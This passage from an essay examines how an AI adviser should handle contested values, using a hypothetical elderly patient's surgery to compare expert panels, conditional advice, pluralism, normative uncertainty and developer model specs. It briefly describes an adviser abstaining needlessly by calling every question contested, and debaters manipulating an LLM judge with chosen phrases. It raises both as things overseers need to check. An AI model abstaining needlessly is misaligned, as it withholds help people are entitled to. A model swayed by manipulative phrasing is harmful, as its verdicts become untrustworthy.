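Delay can also settle a disagreement without anyone noticing. Suppose each day the panel spends discussing the woman's operation lowers her chances of an independent year and of a year in care after surgery by three percentage points each, while her prospects without surgery stay the same. On the earlier scale, A's score for surgery starts at 0.44, against 0.20 for not operating. It falls to 0.22 after four days and 0.17 after five, at which point A would oppose the operation too. The panel could then report a unanimous decision, although nobody's values had changed and A would have operated on the first day.

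Waiting sometimes favours more treatment. If a patient is already on a ventilator, each day of discussion is another day of treatment, which suits A's view better than C's. Before starting a review, a hospital should ask what will happen to the patient in the meantime and who would object.

Experts can avoid some of the delay by working at the same time. Five experts can answer their 12 questions in four hours this way, using 20 hours of working time in total. Delphi takes longer because each round can't start until the previous one ends. A medic with several casualties has no time for either method, so any consultation about whom to treat first has to happen before the emergency.

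### Advice that never arrives

A stricter check can also block good advice. Li and colleagues' protocol rejects an argument that depends on 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 support the claim. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their 150-word limit on critics keeps out more nuanced arguments that might have helped the judge.

Requiring experts to agree also blocks some advice. If a hospital relays a recommendation only when every member of a randomly chosen panel supports the same option, the hospital withholds it whenever one member disagrees.

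| How the profession divides | Advice withheld, panel of three | Advice withheld, panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 27% | 41% |
| 60 to 40 | 72% | 91% |

The hospital would pay more for a larger panel and receive less advice, because each added expert makes the rule stricter. Even on questions where nine doctors in ten agree, a panel of five would withhold its recommendation in about 40% of cases. The woman's doctors would still have to decide whether to operate, and if the hospital withheld the whole report, they would have to decide without the survival forecast, which all three experts accept.

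## What should an adviser say when values stay contested?

An adviser has options besides making a recommendation or staying silent. It could answer the 82-year-old woman's family in at least five ways, each of which leaves a different part of the decision to them.

| Output | What the family might hear |
|---|---|
| One recommendation | We advise surgery. |
| Conditional advice | Surgery is better if she would value a year in full-time care at more than four months of independent life. |
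| A report of the split | One of our three experts would operate and two would not. They disagree about life in care and about the burden of surgery. |
| A search for her values | What did she say when people she knew moved into nursing homes? |
| Abstention with referral | Here is the forecast. We can't recommend either option, but the ethics team can see you tomorrow. |

### One recommendation

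A single recommendation is the easiest advice to act on, and many families want one. In 2009, Douglas White and colleagues showed 169 relatives of intensive care patients two versions of a filmed conversation about life support, only one of which included a recommendation from the doctor. Of the relatives, 56% preferred the version with the recommendation and 42% preferred the one without, so an adviser should ask families whether they want one.

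An adviser can recommend a choice without hiding much when the experts' values all lead to it, as they do under the more favourable forecast. Under the original forecast, an adviser that says only "we advise surgery" hides its view of *w*, the worth of a year in full-time care. It could be more open by adding that it considers such a life worth living, but it would still be using its own values to decide about someone else's life.

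### Advice with a threshold

The adviser could instead work out which values would make surgery the better choice. Surgery is better when 0.1 + 0.3*w* is greater than *b*, the burden of the operation. Solving for *w* gives

*w* > (*b* − 0.1) / 0.3.

If *b* is 0.1, surgery is better when *w* is above 0. If *b* is 0.2, *w* must be above one third. Each further 0.1 of burden raises the threshold by another third. Once *b* passes 0.4, surgery is worse even for someone who thinks a year in care is as good as an independent one.

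Few families could answer a question about *w*, but the numbers can be expressed as time. If the operation would be as bad for her as losing five weeks of independent life (a *b* of 0.1), the adviser can recommend it as long as she would think a year in care better than no year at all. If it would be as bad as losing ten weeks (a *b* of 0.2), the adviser can recommend it only if she would prefer a year in care to four months (a third of a year) of living independently. Health economists use similar questions, called time trade-offs, to measure how people value states of health.

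Experts A, B and C could all accept these two statements, because both follow from a forecast and a formula they all accept. If debaters argued about whether the thresholds are correct, the verdict would no longer depend on which expert judged the debate.

The thresholds do depend on the forecast. Let *p* be the chance of an independent year after surgery, *c* the chance of a year in care after surgery, and *q* the chance of an independent year without surgery. Then surgery is better when

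*w* > (*b* + *q* − *p*) / *c*.

Suppose 60% of patients still survive surgery, but 35% end up in care and 25% live independently. The thresholds then rise from 0 and 0.33 to about 0.14 and 0.43. An adviser that is unsure of the forecast should therefore give a range.

Some philosophers would object that this separates facts from values too neatly. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the two are entangled, and that a word like "cruel" both describes and evaluates. The forecast for the woman also contains judgements about what matters, since it stops at one year and treats everyone in full-time care alike, whether they are alert or barely conscious.

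Such choices can create a disagreement. Suppose patients who regain their independence after surgery typically keep it for two years, while no other patients survive beyond one year. If the adviser counts the second year, surgery is worth 0.6 + 0.3*w* − *b*, and the thresholds fall to −1 and about −0.67. A, B and C would then all operate, so their apparent disagreement about surgery came only from leaving out everything after the first twelve months.

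Putnam concluded that no sharp line separates all facts from all values, but he didn't rule out distinguishing them in some cases. The adviser can still state the time limit and categories used in its forecast, and recalculate with different ones. This will show which value judgements change the advice, though it won't remove all of them from the forecast.

### Reporting how people divide

An adviser who reports the split lets the family know that informed people disagree. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways an AI system can represent a range of views.

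- An **Overton pluralistic** model covers all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from whichever perspective the user asks for.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

In the woman's case, an Overton response would set out the reasoning of all three experts. A steerable adviser could explain what follows if she shared C's view of care. A distributional one would recommend surgery to one family in three and advise the others against it. That is useful for simulating a survey of doctors, but each family needs to hear how the experts are divided. Nicole Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were better at describing how a group's opinions divide than at reproducing that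 division in their own answers.

Tests of all three kinds have found weaknesses, though newer models may do better. Sorensen and colleagues reported that the usual training on human preferences can make a model's answers less like the spread of views in a population. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means holders of every viewpoint felt represented. Also in 2025, Anudeex Shetty and colleagues tested eight models on value-laden health questions and found that existing methods for making models pluralistic did a poor job of reflecting the variety of people's health beliefs.

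In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a model by its whole spread of answers instead of a single verdict. Johnson's test compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion and abortion. The wording of a question can distort such a test. In 2022, Google's LaMDA model gave different answers about the importance of family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". One answer to one wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model's answers are spread, or of how opinion is divided in the profession it is imitating.

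Reporting a disagreement can also create false balance by making a lopsided dispute look even. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. They were worse at telling which claims had broad agreement among economists, even though they had seen the numbers. So an adviser that gives the vote count and then one paragraph for each side may still mislead the family.

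The remedy for the forecast is to say plainly that all three experts accept it. The value question is harder to fix, because the share of doctors who hold a value doesn't show how much it should count. If an adviser in Donald Oken's day had given each view space in proportion to its support among doctors, it would have spent most of its answer on the case for hiding cancer diagnoses from patients.

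### Finding out what she would want

Nothing the woman said or wrote settles how she would weigh the results, but her family might remember how she coped with an earlier illness, or what she gave up to stay in her own home. The adviser can ask about these things, and should distinguish what she did from what her relatives infer.

Relatives often guess wrong about which treatment a patient would want. A 2006 review of 16 studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people choosing for a patient predicted the patient's preferences correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed their wishes with them. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed using a computer to predict a patient's choice from the preferences of similar people, and Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could learn from the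 patient's own writing.

Even an accurate prediction leaves a problem. Suppose the hospital thinks the woman is equally likely to share A's view of care (*w* = 0.8) or C's (*w* = −0.2), and takes *b* to be 0.1. Her family believe she shares C's view. If they are right 68% of the time, there is a 32% chance that she shares A's. Her expected *w* is then

0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × (−0.2) = 0.12,

which is above the threshold of 0. A hospital that went by the average would operate on a woman whose family thought she would refuse, because the operation would benefit her more if they were wrong than it would harm her if they were right.

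Whether this is acceptable depends on why the family's view matters. If it is only evidence about her interests, the hospital should combine it with everything else it knows. If the family have the authority to speak for her, the hospital shouldn't overrule them with a calculation. The adviser can't tell from the forecast which of these is the case, and in many places the law already determines who speaks for her.

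### Acting while unsure about values

The hospital may have all the facts and still not know which values to use. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls this normative uncertainty and argues that judges often face it. It differs from disagreement because even a judge sitting alone can be unsure what they ought to do.

Cox objects to choosing the most plausible theory and building it into the machine, using two cases about an imaginary machine called Chief Justice Robot. In the first, ruling for the plaintiff is safe whichever of two legal theories is correct, but a robot that follows only the likelier theory might rule for the defendant. In the second, the likelier theory has at least a 90% chance of being correct. It favours the defendant, but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as only a minor mistake. A robot that follows this theory alone would rule for the defendant to avoid that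 minor mistake, even though the other theory treats such a ruling as a huge one.

The first problem could arise with the woman's operation. Suppose *b* is 0.1, and the hospital is 51% confident that *w* is 0 and 49% confident that it is 0.8. If *w* is 0, both options score 0.2. If *w* is 0.8, surgery is better by 0.24. Surgery is never worse and may be much better, but a hospital that assumed *w* was 0 would have no reason to prefer it.

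The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a moral theory. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's score by the probability that the theory is correct, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

EC(option) = Σ P(theory) × score of the option under that theory.

If the hospital considers all three experts equally likely to be right, this amounts to averaging their scores. The average favours surgery because A's preference for it (0.24) is larger than B's and C's preferences against it combined (0.04 and 0.06). The hospital needs only about 17% confidence in A's view to favour surgery if it divides the rest equally between B and C.

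This calculation assumes all three experts use the same scale. But C might think forcing someone into dependence is a grave wrong that the scale understates. Multiplying all of C's scores by five wouldn't change how C ranks the options, but C's objection would grow from 0.06 to 0.30 and the average would turn against surgery. Cox points out that theories may disagree about the scale or have no scale at all, so nobody can rely on a common one.

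William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose rescaling the theories so that each theory's scores have the same variance. When there are only two options, this gives every theory an equally strong preference, so the calculation becomes a vote weighted by confidence. With equal confidence in all three experts, the answer would be not to operate. Whether the woman has the operation therefore depends on theScaling method chosen.

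A moral parliament, developed by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, needs no common scale. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. In a simple vote, the delegates for B and C would defeat surgery. In a negotiation, A's delegates might propose the smaller operation that the reviewer found, which B and C rank first and A ranks above no surgery. A's delegates might also give way in another case in return for support in this one. But the result depends on the bargaining rules and on which options the delegates may discuss, and philosophers haven't agreed on either.

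Hedging between theories also makes a decision harder to explain. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty often can't give an explanation that both justifies the ruling and describes how they reached it. An adviser could face the same difficulty. Suppose it recommends surgery because there is a 20% chance that A is right, in which case much would be lost without the operation. It would mislead the family if it told them that life in care is clearly worth living, and to explain its actual reasoning it would have to admit that it thinks A is probably wrong.

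The uncertainty can be settled once, with a rule for many cases, or separately in each case, and the two approaches can give conflicting results. Cox calls this issue the scope of choice. Cox thinks a general rule is probably right for self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, but that courts may exist partly to confront hard cases. By the same reasoning, a hospital might want a fixed rule for battlefield-style triage but not for an operation it has a day to discuss with the family.

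### Agreeing on a standard first

The economist Robin Hanson suggests another approach in Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*. Two people debate a policy claim with a language model as the judge. All three first state a position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Over three rounds, the debaters submit analyses that cite expert findings, and the model responds and revises its position. Hanson hopes this will move the model from conventional wisdom towards what experts know. He adds that the participants could agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about it again.

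A and C could agree to judge the woman's operation only by what she would have wanted. They could then have a factual debate about the evidence of her wishes. But they might never agree on a standard. If A proposed the average value that the public gives to a year in care, C could object that most people have never lived in care. Agreement may be easier before a particular patient arrives, when nobody knows which treatment the standard will favour.

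A verdict based on an agreed standard applies only to people who accept it, so the adviser should state that standard along with the verdict. Agreeing on a standard doesn't resolve two further objections from readers of Hanson's post: that debaters could manipulate the model with the right phrases, and that people already accuse language models of political bias.

### Abstaining and sending people elsewhere

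When an adviser says it doesn't know, it could mean that the forecast is uncertain, that neither option is better, or that the decision belongs to someone else, and the family need to know which.

An adviser that declines to make a recommendation can still help in other ways. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, distinguished useful referrals from empty ones (OpenAI, 2025). If someone asked whether to buy a particular share, the model was to decline to give direct financial advice but offer general information and help with the decision. An answer that did little more than say the model wasn't a licensed adviser broke the rules. For the woman, a useful referral would include the forecast, the thresholds and the name of someone who can meet the family.

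A person in a crisis may need more than this. Suppose the woman's condition worsens at night and her doctors have an hour to decide. The ethics team won't arrive in time, and doing nothing is also a choice. Emergency doctors generally treat patients who can't consent and whose wishes are unknown, partly because they can stop a treatment later but can't bring back someone who has died. That is a good reason to put her on a ventilator for the night, but a weaker reason for the operation, since nobody can undo its burden. The hospital should choose its emergency default in advance and publish it. The adviser should tell the family that it is following this default and has not determined what is best for her.

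Neutrality can also be wrong when the person asking is in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's 2025 rules required models to always advise people in imminent danger of harming themselves to seek immediate help. In another example, a user who had gone two nights without sleep wanted to fly to Iceland to "connect the final dots". The model was supposed to encourage the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trusted, and not to look up flights. Both recommendations are based on values, but few people would want the model to present the other side.

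### What overseers can check

Each output gives the oversight methods something different to examine.

| Output | Debate | Decomposition | Expert panel | Adversarial reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Whether the forecast survives attack | Which steps depend on values | How many experts agree | Hidden premises and inconsistent cases |
| Conditional advice | Whether the threshold follows | Each number in the formula | Whether experts with opposing values accept it | Missing options and arbitrary time limits |
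| Report of the split | Whether it describes each side fairly | Which weights the experts dispute | The size of the split, if the panel is large | Missing viewpoints and false balance |
| Search for her values | Whether the evidence supports the inference | Her own words, separate from relatives' guesses | Whether the questions to the family are sound | Signs that the adviser's values have replaced hers |
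| Abstention | Whether someone could answer after all | Which parts the adviser can still answer | Whether the experts really disagree | Cases where the adviser abstains needlessly |

None of these methods can confirm that *w* should be 0.8. This matters least for conditional advice, because the adviser doesn't have to claim that any value of *w* is right. The search for her values is the hardest to check, because a panel of doctors knows nothing about her that the family doesn't, and a debate between skilled AI systems could make a vague memory of one conversation sound like a settled wish.

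An adviser could avoid every mistake by calling every question contested, so its abstentions need a separate check. A hospital could give the adviser cases on which experts agree, such as the woman's case under the favourable forecast, and count how often it still declines to answer.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers already have to write rules for contested questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone can accept, and intelligence alone doesn't show how to trade one value against another.

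Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, its models were generally supposed to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, "without taking a stance". They were to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views, make the strongest case for each position, and give more space to positions with wider acceptance and stronger evidence. They were not supposed to avoid a subject just because it was controversial, since OpenAI considers refusal a way of favouring the status quo. If a user asked whether to leave a partner, the models were to help the user think it through without giving a verdict.

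OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for people's own agency. Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the person wants to hear. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should describe the views of both the decision's supporters and its critics.

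The new rules also endorse something close to conditional advice. Infobae describes an example in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it. An adviser could likewise tell the woman's family that, based on what they said about her garden, it is assuming she valued her independence, and let them correct it.

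The rules are harder to apply when the person concerned can't answer. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI tells the model to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction of their decision as the decision itself. The woman will never make the decision, so a prediction may be all that anyone has. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI accepts its models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

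Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that relies more on judgement and character than on rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and it should generally not volunteer its own opinion. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should say plainly what the evidence shows when it is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay uncertain between ethical theories instead of adopting one, which is close to what Cox recommends for judges.

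A hospital that builds its adviser on one of these models may change how the model behaves. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI noted that the user might not know about the instruction. It generally gave developers wide latitude to do this, although some kinds of deliberate deception broke its usage policies. A hospital could similarly tell its adviser to lean against expensive operations. The family could not tell this from the advice, so the hospital should publish any instruction that affects how its adviser weighs values.

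### Who decides that a question is contested?

All these rules depend on first judging which questions are open. The 2025 rules told OpenAI's models to call genocide and slavery wrong, and to say without hesitation that tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI called a show of balance in such cases "false neutrality". Few people would disagree with these examples, but respectable people once disagreed about slavery, and people who now think that euthanasia violates a fundamental right could ask why euthanasia isn't on the list.

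The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a fourth doctor, D, agrees with A about the burden of surgery but sets *w* at −2, because D regards dependent people as a burden on everyone else. Including D lowers the average *w* from about 0.27 to −0.3 and changes the averaged result from surgery to no surgery. The hospital has a good reason to leave D out, since D's number reflects the convenience of others and not the woman's own life, but that reason is a value judgement that D would dispute.

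The hospital can't avoid making such judgements, but it can limit how much depends on them. D's number would change an average or a report of how doctors divide, but not the thresholds for conditional advice. For the other outputs, the hospital can publish whose views it excluded and why, and let patients' groups and its own staff challenge those exclusions.
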